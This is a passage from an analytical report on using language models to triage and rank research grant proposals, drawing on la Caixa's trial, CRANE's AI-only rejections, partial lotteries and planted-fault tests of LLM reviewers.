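The cost rule assumes that the funder could review everything, but often it can't. If it has reviewers for only half the submissions, choosing which to review by lottery would lose 50% of the fundable ones, while using a grader with a rho of 0.26 would lose 35%. In a call with 100 fundable submissions, the grader would save 15 more than the lottery, for the cost of running a model. Thelwall and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's scores might do better than chance for funders that already choose partly at random.

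The other realistic alternative is a quick human decision. A single British reviewer, with the correlation of 0.34 estimated earlier, would reject about 30% of fundable submissions when cutting the bottom half and 8% when cutting the bottom fifth. The model would reject 35% and 10%, which is not much worse. An administrator or editor who skimmed each submission might do no better than the model.

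Editors at many business and management journals reject 40% to 70% of submissions without review, according to *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025). The paper warns that editors make more wrong rejections as submissions increase and each one gets less attention, but it does not measure how many.

There is some evidence that journals' rejections are better than chance. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* followed rejected manuscripts that later appeared elsewhere and found that they earned about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. But that average is weak evidence of how many of the rejected papers were excellent.

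Full review is an imperfect standard too. Bartoš and Martinková estimate that about 40% of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) applications in the top 18% by reviewers' scores did not belong there, because reviewers disagree. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* cites a comparison in which a simplified review process with smaller panels and shorter proposals agreed with the standard one about 75% of the time, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

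These are good reasons to compare a grader with what a funder would otherwise do, instead of with perfection, but they do not make rho a better test of the grader. A lottery also has an advantage over a weak grader because it treats every kind of submission alike. A model that tends to underrate a particular kind of work will do so in every funding call, so applicants who reapply will face the same disadvantage.

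Human triage can also be much more careful than a single reader's judgment. *Streamlined Review Procedures Used In CSR*, from the NIH's Center for Scientific Review, describes how reviewers sort applications into an upper and a lower half. The panel does not discuss or score the lower half. This cut is as severe as the harshest one in the table, but several experts take part in the decision.

Vener et al. (1993), in *A Statistical-Model Validating Triage for the Peer-Review Process*, estimated how likely an earlier NIH triage scheme was to reject a highly competitive application. Five reviewers judged each application independently, and the scheme rejected it only if at least four voted that it was not competitive. Under the model's assumptions, the chance of rejecting a highly competitive application was at most 1.4%.

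In a trial with 73 applications, the triage scheme rejected 19. Four others received three negative votes, one short of rejection. After full review, two of these four were not recommended and the other two scored 250 or worse, when funding required a score below 190. Since these borderline applications were so far from being funded, the 19 rejected ones were probably no closer, but none of them received the full review needed to confirm this.

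## What funders' triage schemes have reported

Funders usually lack the evidence to judge a triage scheme, because the submissions it rejects never get a full review. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona avoided this problem for one year by running an AI triage alongside its normal selection without acting on the results. Other schemes have left less evidence, and one caused such an outcry that the funder agreed to start its review again.

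### La Caixa's hidden trial

The foundation's biomedical programme for Spain and Portugal receives several hundred proposals a year and funds about one in twenty. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8, and about 80 go on to interviews. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation added a triage step before the expert review.

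The triage uses three small language models specialized in biomedical text. The developers trained them on the full text of earlier proposals, without applicants' personal information, and the scores that experts gave those proposals. Unlike the graders discussed so far, these models do not use a prompt that lists criteria. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. For the 2023 call, the bottom class corresponded to expert scores below 5.54. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.

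Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then briefly check each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, it goes to full review. The human check is partly a legal precaution, since EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

In the 2022 trial, all 546 proposals went through the normal process, so the foundation could see whether the triage would have rejected any that went on to win funding. The models flagged 116 proposals for rejection. The two reviewers overruled the models on 30 of them and confirmed the other 86 as rejections. One of those 86 won funding in the real process. Its description was very different from those of projects that usually succeed, and the outside experts had given it mixed reviews because they thought its impact might be too local.

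At a success rate of 5% to 6%, the programme funded about 30 proposals that year, so the wrong-rejection rate was around 3%. A lottery that rejected 86 proposals would have lost 16% of the winners on average. With so few winners, this is weak evidence that the triage did better than a lottery, which would have lost one or none of them roughly one time in 30.

The interview shortlist provides a stronger test. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention only one flagged proposal that reached the interviews, the one that won. If the models had flagged 116 proposals at random, they would have flagged about 17 of the 80 that were shortlisted. Under the joint-normal model used earlier to estimate losses, a grader with a rho of 0.26 would have flagged about eight of the 80, and one with a rho of 0.60 about one. La Caixa's models therefore seem to have been much better at recognizing weak proposals than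 the prompted model in the British study, perhaps because they learned from the same programme's past scores.

Expert scores poorly predict which shortlisted proposals win. In the 2020 call, the 12 proposals moved an average of 3.79 places between the expert ranking and the ranking after interviews. Random shuffling would move them 3.97 places on average. A model's rho with the expert scores would therefore be very weak evidence of whether it could pick the eventual winners, though the triage doesn't require the model to pick them.

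The human check was less useful than intended. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the interviews, and both reviewers confirmed the one rejection that was a mistake. The foundation also mixed 13 unflagged proposals into the pile, and the reviewers agreed to discard one that later won funding. That project was also unlike the usual winners, so the reviewers' quick reading had the same weakness as the models.

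At a workshop afterwards, the reviewers worried that knowing a proposal had been flagged made it hard to read it neutrally. The foundation did not want to hide the flags, because reviewers would then have to read every proposal as carefully as in a full review. Instead, it plans to stress that passing a weak proposal does much less harm than rejecting a good one. Some reviewers doubted that the triage saved enough to be worthwhile and suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening. The foundation rejected this because about 30% of the proposals reaching the experts were still immature.

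### La Caixa's results since the trial

In 2023, the foundation began rejecting proposals based on the triage. The 2025 figures below come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which summarizes a *Nature* news report, and the 2026 figures come from ”la Caixa” Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026).

| Call | Submitted | Flagged by the models | Rescued by reviewers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
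| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (on paper only) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | – | – | 78 |

The triage has become more lenient. The share of proposals rejected fell from 16% in the trial to 10% in 2026, and the share of flagged proposals that reviewers rescued rose from 26% in the trial to 38% in 2025.

Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz, who works on the scheme, told *Nature* that the foundation was removing proposals with "no chance of being finally selected", but the trial does not support such a strong claim. If one rejection in 86 is a mistake, as in 2022, the 217 rejections in the three live calls would include two or three proposals that the foundation would otherwise have funded. One mistake is too few for a reliable estimate, and the trial is consistent with anything from none to about 14 such proposals. The foundation funded about 100 proposals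 in those three calls.

Indirect evidence from 2023 suggests that most of the 63 rejected proposals would have failed anyway, because even the borderline ones did badly. Only one of the 35 rescued proposals reached the interviews, as did only one of those flagged by just one or two of the three models, and neither won. This inference is weakest for highly unusual proposals, which may get very low ratings from all three models and both reviewers, as the wrongly rejected one did in 2022.

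The triage may still save the foundation money. Selection costs about 3% of the programme's funding, or roughly €1,500 per proposal in 2023. If one in 86 of the rejected proposals is fundable, rejecting them without review saves money as long as each lost project costs the foundation less than about €130,000. Grants can be as large as €1 million, but when a fundable proposal is rejected, the money goes to another project.

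This calculation overstates the savings from triage, because the €1,500 includes the cost of interviews that few of the rejected proposals would have reached. It also leaves out the cost of the human check. In 2025, two reviewers read each of the 122 flagged proposals, making 244 quick readings. According to ”la Caixa” Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025), at least three experts assessed each proposal at the next stage, so rejecting 76 saved at least 228 full reviews. The scheme saves effort only if a quick reading takes much less time than a full review.

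A wrong rejection at this stage also stops a researcher from leading a proposal the following year, under the rules in ”la Caixa” Foundation's *caixaresearch health call* (2026). The same ban applies after a low score from the experts, but those applicants have had a full review. In 2024, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues said their main concern was that applicants could not contest a confirmed rejection. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025), in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, listed plans to give the public access to the algorithm and make its results easier to explain.

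Mistakes could also build up over time. The foundation retrains the models every year, and rejected proposals have no expert scores to train on. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to add them as examples of the bottom class, with human experts overseeing the data. If those experts miss a wrong rejection, it would train the models to reject similar proposals in future.

They also recommend checking whether the models flag a disproportionate number of proposals led by women. A study before the trial had found no evidence of systematic bias in the programme's past selections. The published results for 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check of the whole triage, including the human reviewers. The triage removed 11.5% of proposals led by women and 9.0% of those led by men (counting one withdrawal), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

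Among the proposals that reached the experts in those years, 10.8% of those led by women and 15.2% of those led by men made the shortlist. This gap is less likely to be due to chance, though it might reflect differences in the proposals instead of bias. Models trained on the experts' scores could learn whatever causes the gap, including any bias.

### Keywords against a language model in India

The Indian study by Nagarajappa and colleagues tested two kinds of triage on past applications. A national funding call that favored policy research over technology had received 959 proposals, and a screening committee had passed 323 of them to expert peer review. The researchers asked whether software could have made the same choice from the proposals' stated objectives. They tested mainly for fit with the call and paid little attention to quality.

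One method searched for keywords that people had chosen to reflect the call's priorities. The other used a language model to judge, yes or no, whether each proposal's objectives matched the call's themes. The researchers also added fixed rules that excluded proposals containing phrases outside the call's scope. No human checked either method's rejections.

| | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
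| Proposals rejected | 589 | 715 |
| Share of the committee's choices lost | 21% | 54% |
| Expected loss if the same number were rejected by lottery | 61% | 75% |
| Rho with the committee's decisions | 0.59 | 0.33 |

The language model did worse partly because it rejected more proposals. If it had kept another 126 at random, to match the number the keywords kept, it would still have kept about 55% of the committee's choices, against 79% for the keywords.

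The result is still weak evidence against language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model they used or show how many of its errors came from the fixed exclusion rules. They also do not describe testing the keywords on new proposals, which matters because choosing the keywords after seeing the committee's decisions would have given them an unfair advantage.

The study also overstates its case when it describes the lost proposals as ones the committee judged "fundable". The committee had decided only that these proposals deserved peer review, and many would have failed at that stage. The study does not show how many eventual grant winners either method would have rejected.

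The rho values in the table are calculated from the study's published counts. This is possible because rho for two sets of yes-or-no decisions depends only on how many proposals fall into each of the four combinations. Values calculated this way tend to be lower than those from full scores. If the committee and the model had both applied cutoffs to bell-shaped scores, a rho of about 0.51 between those scores would have produced the counts that give the model's rho of 0.33.

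With a cut that removed three-quarters of the submissions, this model eliminated more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted, even though its rho of 0.51 would compare well with the Swedish and British results.

The funder could have combined the two methods, as la Caixa combines its three models, and rejected a proposal only when both methods rejected it. This would have removed 495 proposals and lost at most 68 of the committee's choices, since it could lose only proposals that the keyword method also rejected.

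### Stanford Impact Labs and MIT Solve

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, also tested an AI system on past applications. The funder receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers, including academics, practitioners and its own staff, score them all and shortlist about 15 for specialists to assess. The system, described in the funder's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, could help with this first round of review.

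Several AI agents first research each proposal's field and assess the proposal from an academic and a practical point of view. Another agent then compares proposals in pairs and explains which is stronger. The Elo system, which Huang and Zhou also used, turns more than a thousand of these comparisons into a full ranking. The process took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual human review.

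On more than 200 applications from four earlier years, the system identified the proposals that Stanford Impact Labs had funded about as well as the generalists did. The comparison favored the generalists, because proposals normally had to get past them to be funded. If they had rejected a good proposal, the test would have counted the system as wrong for choosing it.

The test may also have helped the system because its agents review the literature, and a project funded three years earlier may have since produced papers or announcements that an unfunded one could not. Limiting the agents to material from before the original decision would rule this out. The small number of grants is another limitation. If Stanford Impact Labs had funded a tenth of the 200 applications, or 20, two projects would change recall by ten percentage points.

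The organization was right to compare the system with funding decisions instead of relying on a rank correlation with the generalists' scores. The system recommended a somewhat different shortlist, and using rho would have meant treating every difference as an error. Some might have been errors, but in other cases the system might have picked good proposals that the generalists missed.

People at Stanford Impact Labs still review every proposal, so the system cannot reject anything on its own. During the 2025–26 round, decision-makers assessed proposals as usual, then read the AI reports before settling the shortlist. The reports informed some decisions about borderline proposals and later helped staff find specialist reviewers. The organization let applicants opt out.

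Removing the human review would save little, because the system costs only about $40 less per proposal than the generalists. If losing a good project cost $20,000, rejecting a proposal without human review would make sense only when its chance of being fundable was below 0.2%. For a funder with so few applications, the extra analysis is probably worth more than the savings.

Stanford Impact Labs cites MIT Solve, which supports social enterprises through open competitions, as a good example of a funder that evaluates such tools in public. MIT Solve's screening sorted 2,901 applications into pass, fail and review. The review category matters because doubtful applications can go to a person, whereas a grader limited to pass and fail would have to guess.

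To assess such a scheme, a funder would need to know how many of the applications marked "fail" its staff would have passed. Rho could not show this, because it would also count disagreements between "pass" and "review", which take up only some staff time.

### The CRANE call

Times Higher Education reported on September 25, 2026, that CRANE, the cybersecurity research network supported by UKRI, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a call without anyone reading them (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*).

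The resulting criticism also reached UKRI. The University of Sheffield's list of press coverage includes a *Science* article about researchers' dismay and a *Research Professional* article in which the funder defended its data security.

On October 5, Times Higher Education reported that CRANE would look again at every application in the call, including those that had passed triage. This is fairer than reading only the rejected half, because all applicants will compete under the same process.

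Such a severe cut needs a very good grader. By the earlier estimates, even a grader with a rho of 0.60 would reject about one in seven fundable submissions, although publishing a correlation that high might have reassured the applicants.

The reassessment could show how many good proposals the triage removed, but CRANE would need to hide the earlier results from reviewers and then publish how many winners came from the rejected half. Even in a small call, if all ten funded proposals came from the half that had passed, that would be strong evidence that the triage worked, because a lottery would produce that result only about once in a thousand calls. If four or five came from the rejected half, the triage would look little better than a lottery.

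### Reversing rejections and counting mistakes

A human check and a count of wrong rejections do different jobs, and a scheme can have one without the other.

| Scheme | Share rejected | Who could reverse a rejection | Evidence on wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Caixa, 2022 trial | 16%, on paper | Either of two reviewers | One funded proposal lost |
| La Caixa since 2023 | 10% to 13% | Either of two reviewers, with no appeal reported | Results of borderline cases only |
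| Indian language model | 75%, on paper | Nobody | 175 proposals chosen for peer review lost |
| Stanford Impact Labs | None | People review everything | Comparison with past funding decisions |
| CRANE | 50% | Nobody before the rejections | Possible after the reassessment |

La Caixa's experience shows why a human check is not enough. If the foundation had started rejecting proposals in 2022 without a trial, it would have seen two experienced reviewers overrule the models on 30 proposals, and the safeguard would have appeared to work. It would not have known that none of the 30 could reach the interviews, or that the reviewers had approved the rejection of a future winner.

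The share of submissions rejected also affects how much a human check can achieve. The consultancy Technopolis Group points out that the decisive choices in competitive calls often concern proposals in the middle of the range. La Caixa's triage removes about a tenth of the proposals, mostly far from the middle, so its reviewers can reasonably be asked to look only for obvious mistakes. After a cut like CRANE's, many of the rejected proposals would be close to average, and a reviewer would need to do almost a full review to decide which deserved another chance.

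## Breaking ties between submissions with near-equal scores

A funder's money often runs out partway through a group of submissions with similar scores. At present, a committee may reread them and choose which to fund. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that using a model's scores to choose could be at least as fair and quicker or, failing that, could give the committee a provisional order to work from.

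Ties are common. Three reviewers who give whole-number scores from 1 to 6 can produce only 16 different averages. In a call with 524 proposals, like the British engineering one, that works out to about 33 proposals per average score, with more than that in the middle of the range.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

The evidence for a model tie-break consists of correlations over whole calls, and these depend mainly on pairs of submissions that are far apart. Under the joint-normal model used earlier for triage losses, the chance that a grader puts two submissions in the experts' order is

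Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

where d is the gap between the two expert scores in standard deviations and r is the Pearson correlation that corresponds to rho.

| Gap in expert scores (standard deviations) | Grader with rho 0.26 | Grader with rho 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 58% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 54% |

At a rho of 0.26, pairs of submissions whose scores are more than one standard deviation apart account for 77% of the agreement beyond chance, though they make up slightly less than half of all pairs. Pairs within 0.2 of a standard deviation make up 11% of all pairs and account for 1% of that agreement. The British model's overall agreement rate of 57% to 61% is therefore a poor guide to choosing between submissions with near-equal scores.

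Landesberg found a similar gap in real data. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but 0.27 among chatbot responses to the same prompt, because much of the agreement came from differences between prompts. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and gave similar responses the same score about two-thirds of the time.

The model did much better when asked which of two responses was better. It nearly always picked a winner in pairs that its own scores had tied, and its choice matched the reference scores 78.5% of the time. Accuracy rose from 66% for small gaps in the reference scores to 94% for large ones. A funder using a model to break ties should probably have it compare the submissions directly instead of reusing its separate scores. However, Landesberg had reference scores that separated the responses, which a funder with tied submissions lacks.

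### How measures of agreement treat ties

If two submissions have the same expert score, swapping their places in the model's ranking doesn't change rho. In the earlier example where one reviewer gave A, B and C a 5, the model ranked them third, fifth and first. If it had assigned those three places in any other order, rho would still have been 0.28, and Kendall's tau-b would also have been the same. A published coefficient therefore doesn't measure how well a model breaks exact ties.

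Near-ties barely affect rho. Suppose experts rank two submissions 100th and 101st out of 500, and the model places them 200 ranks apart. Swapping the model's ranks for the two would change rho by about 0.00002. *Street-Level AI* (2025), which ranks households by their scores on assessment tools, broke ties at random in ten different ways. Rho between any two of the resulting rankings was above 0.98, although a household at the cutoff might get help under one and not under another.

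Researchers who test automatic scoring of translations have paid more attention to ties, because human raters often give several translations the same score. Some leave out the tied pairs, as *PEAR* (2026) does in a comparison with an older system that cannot output ties. Others, Deutsch and colleagues among them, use the measure described earlier, which gives credit for recognizing ties. Many automatic scorers produce scores so fine-grained that they almost never tie exactly, so Deutsch and colleagues added a step called tie calibration. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and picks the threshold that gives the best agreement with the human raters.

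*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) argues against choosing that threshold on the test data, and finds that the current method favors scorers with continuous scores. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) describes the question as still open. A funder could make the same mistake by choosing how close two scores must be to count as tied only after seeing which cutoff makes the model look best.

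Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, object that rank-based measures penalize reversing two nearly equal translations as heavily as reversing two very different ones. For each pair of translations of the same text, they instead calculate the difference in human scores and the difference in automatic scores, then correlate the two sets of differences, so near-ties have little effect on the result. As a check, they ranked new rounds of human ratings alongside the automatic scorers, which the human ratings should beat. For English to German, two new rounds came first and second by their measure, but fifth and eighth by the measure that credits ties.

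Machine translation researchers now use soft pairwise accuracy to compare whole systems. This metric gives a scorer credit for being about as certain as human raters are about which of two systems is better (*TASER*, 2025).

These measures are better than rho for judging a grader overall, but they don't show whether it can break ties. A grader that tied every pair the experts tied would do very well on them but be useless for choosing between those submissions.

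### Asking a fresh reviewer

A tie-break should be judged by whether the model's score predicts a fresh reviewer's score among submissions that the first reviewers scored alike. A funder can test this on past submissions that had several reviewers:

1. Set aside one reviewer's score for each submission, chosen at random, and average the others.
2. Within each call, group the submissions that have the same average.
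3. Within each group, count how often the model prefers the submission that the held-out reviewer scored higher, leaving out pairs that this reviewer scored equally.
4. Combine the groups, then repeat the test with a second held-out reviewer in place of the model.

The groups need to be narrow, or the model will get credit for differences that the first reviewers had already noticed.

The British data include individual reviewers' scores, so this test could be run on them. The correlations that Thelwall and colleagues published already allow a rough forecast, assuming that three experts have scored each submission, that different experts' deviations are unrelated, and that the model is equally accurate at every level of quality.

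| Tie-breaker | Agrees with a fresh expert | Picks the higher ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50% | 50% |
| Model, after three reviewers | 53% | 59% |
| Another reviewer | 54% | 62% |
| Model, after three panel members | 52% | 54% |
| Another panel member | 56% | 64% |

The last column is higher because a single fresh expert is a noisy check. It also supports the proposal more strongly than the earlier 52% for close pairs did. British reviewers agree so weakly that submissions with the same average can still differ considerably in their ideal scores, and the model has some information about that difference. After three reviewers, the model would be nearly as good a tie-breaker as a fourth reviewer.

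UKRI makes its final choices at the panel stage, though, where the model would be only slightly better than a coin. (The 64% for another panel member is probably too high, since panel members read the same reviews and their errors are likely to be related.)

The forecast would also be wrong if the model were less accurate near the funding line than elsewhere, so the test has to include enough submissions near the line. The 53% in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 within the tied groups, and a funder would need about 700 submissions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. The four British calls together have more than enough proposals, but most are not close to the line.

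If the held-out reviewers share a prejudice with the model, that prejudice will raise the model's score on the test. Perrella and colleagues check for this kind of problem with what they call a sentinel, a scorer that lacks the information it would need to do the job properly. One of their sentinels scored translations from the original text alone. When they pooled all the Chinese-to-English translations, it outranked a scorer based on GPT-4, probably by picking up on features of texts that are hard to translate. It dropped to the bottom of the ranking when they compared only translations of the same text. A funder could build a sentinel that uses only the topic and length of each submission. If it broke ties as well as the full model, the model's success would probably have little to do with the quality of the ideas.

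A lottery among tied submissions would also make the results of funded projects a fairer standard for judging the model's scores, because the winners would be a random sample of the tied submissions. The funder could record the scores before the draw, keep them from everyone involved, and later compare them with what the projects achieved.

### Panels, further reviews and lotteries

Panel discussion is the usual way to settle close calls. A panel can discard a review that is clearly biased or uninformed, and it can consider the balance of the portfolio, which no individual score reflects. It is less clear whether panels pick better proposals. In a 2012 paper that Thelwall and colleagues cite, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues concluded that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable. Sandström and Thelwall write that discussion can reduce disagreement but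 that final decisions often depend on negotiation.

More reviews are the most direct way to reduce noise in scores, but reviewers are already scarce. Under the table's assumptions, three more reviewers would pick the submission with the higher ideal score 69% of the time, compared with 62% for one more.

Many funders now use a partial lottery, which leaves some of the choice to chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using one in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) describe the two main designs in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. Most of these funders set a quality threshold and draw at random from everything above it. The Swiss funder estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal. It funds proposals whose range lies entirely above a provisional funding line, rejects those whose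 range lies entirely below it, and draws at random from the rest.

The width of those ranges determines how many proposals enter the draw. Because lotteries are controversial, the funder chose to start with fairly narrow 50% intervals, according to *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021). The same paper cites a survey in which most applicants to the New Zealand scheme accepted random selection.

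A lottery lets panels spend less time on choices they can't make well. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) quotes the UK Metascience Unit, a government body, as saying that panel members can "agree to disagree" and leave the result to chance.

The British Academy has used a lottery for its small research grants since 2022. Its fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a draw picks the winners from the roughly 60% that pass. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. But their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so their chance of success relative to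 other applicants hardly changed. The lottery seems to have affected who applied more than it affected which applicants won.

The academy's chief executive also reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). Nobody yet knows how the lottery has affected the quality of the research. The academy extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out.

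A lottery can also create new arbitrary cutoffs. Using scores from the Swiss funder and two machine learning conferences, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could change a submission's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points, by moving it into or out of the draw. They propose a lottery in which the chance of selection rises linearly with the score, from zero for weak submissions to 100% for strong ones. In their example, four candidates for two awards have chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

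### A small gain and a systematic tilt

If a tie-breaker has any real information about quality, using it should on average beat a random draw. Goldberg and colleagues prove more generally that a funder that knew exactly how review scores relate to quality could always find a fixed rule that did at least as well as any lottery. They still defend lotteries, arguing that real funders don't know that relationship.

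The gain from the British model would be modest. Suppose 40 submissions are tied and the funder has money for 20. A lottery would pick, on average, 10 of the 20 submissions with the highest ideal scores. The model would pick about 12 of them if it broke ties between reviewers' scores, and about 11 if it broke ties between panel members' scores.

Suppose that half of the tied submissions use a style of research that the model marks down by half a standard deviation for no good reason. Applicants who use that style would win 40% of the time and the others 60%, whereas a lottery would give both groups 50%. The funder would still get about 12 of the best 20, so a test of average accuracy would barely detect the problem. To find it, the funder would have to count the winners separately for each kind of submission.

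Committees have biases too, but their members change, while all funders that used the same model would share its biases. Adding a second model might not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrate less accurate models because they mark wrong answers as correct when they make the same mistakes.

Applicants could also learn what a language model scores highly and write for it, a risk that Thelwall and colleagues raise. A lottery reduces the reward for that effort. In the mathematical model of *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018), a lottery open to the best 45% of proposals is as efficient as a competition that funds 45%, no matter how few proposals the lottery funds. If a language model chose among that 45%, applicants would again have a reason to compete for the last few places.

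If a funder used the model's score only to shift the odds slightly, the gap between the two styles of research and the gain in good projects would shrink in the same proportion. Suppose the half of the tied group that the model preferred had a 55% chance of selection and the other half 45%. The gap would fall from 20 percentage points to two, and the gain would fall from nearly two extra good projects to about 0.2.

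When a panel has already scored the submissions, one extra good project in 20 seems too small a gain to justify the risk of bias from letting a model break ties, and a lottery is the better choice. The case for the model is stronger when a funder has only a few reviews and no panel, provided that a held-out-reviewer test on the funder's own submissions shows a gain for each main kind of research it funds.

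## What a model's ranking responds to

Two model graders can agree equally well with experts for different reasons, and those reasons determine whether the agreement will last. Suppose two graders each have a rho of 0.26, but one responds to weaknesses in the proposed methods and the other only to polished writing. Polish has correlated with expert scores at 0.4 because careful researchers tend to write carefully. If applicants start polishing their text with AI and that correlation drops to 0.2, the style-based grader's rho falls to about 0.13, while the methods-based grader's need not change. Under the joint-normal model used earlier, a funder that rejected the bottom half of the style-based grader's ranking would then lose about 42% of fundable submissions instead of 35%.

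### Grading from the summary

The Swedish study gives a first clue to what models use. Thelwall and colleagues list its correlations with expert scores for each model that could process both versions of the applications:

| Model | Title and summary | With the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Magistral Small | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
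| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.21 | 0.12 |

None of the five did better with the main text. With only 142 applications, the differences are too small to show that the extra text did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" and not evaluations in any meaningful sense. They suggest that models may recognize topics or methods that experts in a field tend to value. In tourism research, for example, ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to papers with complex statistics and lower ones to surveys, according to work cited in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*

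The models' scores for applicants' competence also tended to correlate positively with the experts' scores, although the researchers had removed personal information. The models must have based those scores on how applicants described their projects.

The conclusion about guessing is a little too strong. A summary states the research question, and a good question is part of what experts reward, so a human expert who saw only summaries would probably beat chance. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) offers another explanation, that abstracts contain a study's main claims and the details in the full text may distract current models. Still, if the main text adds nothing to the grader's agreement with experts, we have no reason to think the agreement comes from checking the work plan or the sample size.

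A funder using such a grader for triage might as well ask for a summary first, so that rejected applicants don't have to write full proposals.

### Planted faults

A more direct test of what a grader responds to is to damage a submission and see whether the review changes. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, using six computer science proposals to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). They devised 42 kinds of change, each meant to weaken one of six qualities. For example, they cut the budget's staff costs to almost nothing, shortened the timetable, removed a key team member, or deleted the explanations of acronyms.

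GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed the altered proposals in three ways. In the first, it read the whole proposal at once. In the second, it reviewed four groups of sections separately. In the third, a "council" of five personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, wrote separate reviews and ranked one another's, and then a chair combined the reviews. Three other models judged whether each review criticized the planted fault.

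Overall, the reviews caught 21.2% of the faults. The table shows the share for each quality, calculated from the published counts with half credit for partial detections:

| Quality damaged | Whole proposal | By section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Team competency | 9% | 13% | 9% |
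| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| All | 16% | 29% | 16% |

The reviews most often caught faults in the proposal's alignment with the funding call. To create these faults, the researchers altered the call, for example by adding a cross-disciplinary theme, and left the proposal unchanged. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data what such calls usually contain. Without this category, the overall detection rate falls to about 18%.

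No review mentioned the changes to acronyms or the removal of connecting phrases, even though EPSRC reviewers had complained about unexplained acronyms in the original proposals. Thorne and colleagues think the model infers the meaning from context and so does not flag these changes. Faults like these would rarely get a proposal rejected. The model's performance on budgets and timetables is more worrying, since it missed about three-quarters of the faults there when it read the whole proposal at once.

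Reviewing by section also gave the most stable scores. About half the variance in its scores came from real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single reading and 11% for the council. The council processed about eight times as much text as the single reading but caught no more faults.

These rates count the faults that a review mentions, but a ranking depends on the score. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested both the text of reviews and their scores. They had a model damage the reasoning in 133 AI papers, for instance by turning a correlation into a causal claim, and made harmless changes to other copies, such as switching between American and British spelling. None of the automatic reviewers, which ran on older models such as GPT-4.1, lowered its scores significantly more for broken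 reasoning than for harmless edits. Some of the damage was slight enough that a human referee might not have lowered the score either, but the text of the reviews did not become significantly more critical.

Newer models find many more errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught about 61% with either a one-sentence prompt or a very detailed one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% with the short prompt and 37% with the detailed one. In the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 caught 81%, and two small models trained specially on reviews caught less than 3%. The low rate that Thorne and colleagues found may therefore reflect the limits of a small model more than those of model graders in general. But Zubeldia and colleagues planted only objectively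 checkable errors, such as wrong numbers and misquoted sources. They did not test judgements of significance and novelty, which matter a great deal for grants.

Missing information is harder to detect. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, including a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A proposal's fatal flaw can easily be an omission too, such as a missing control group.

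Catching errors is also different from ranking. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were correct. A grader that criticizes every submission this much could catch most planted faults and still fail to score sound submissions above flawed ones.

### A good summary and a fatal flaw

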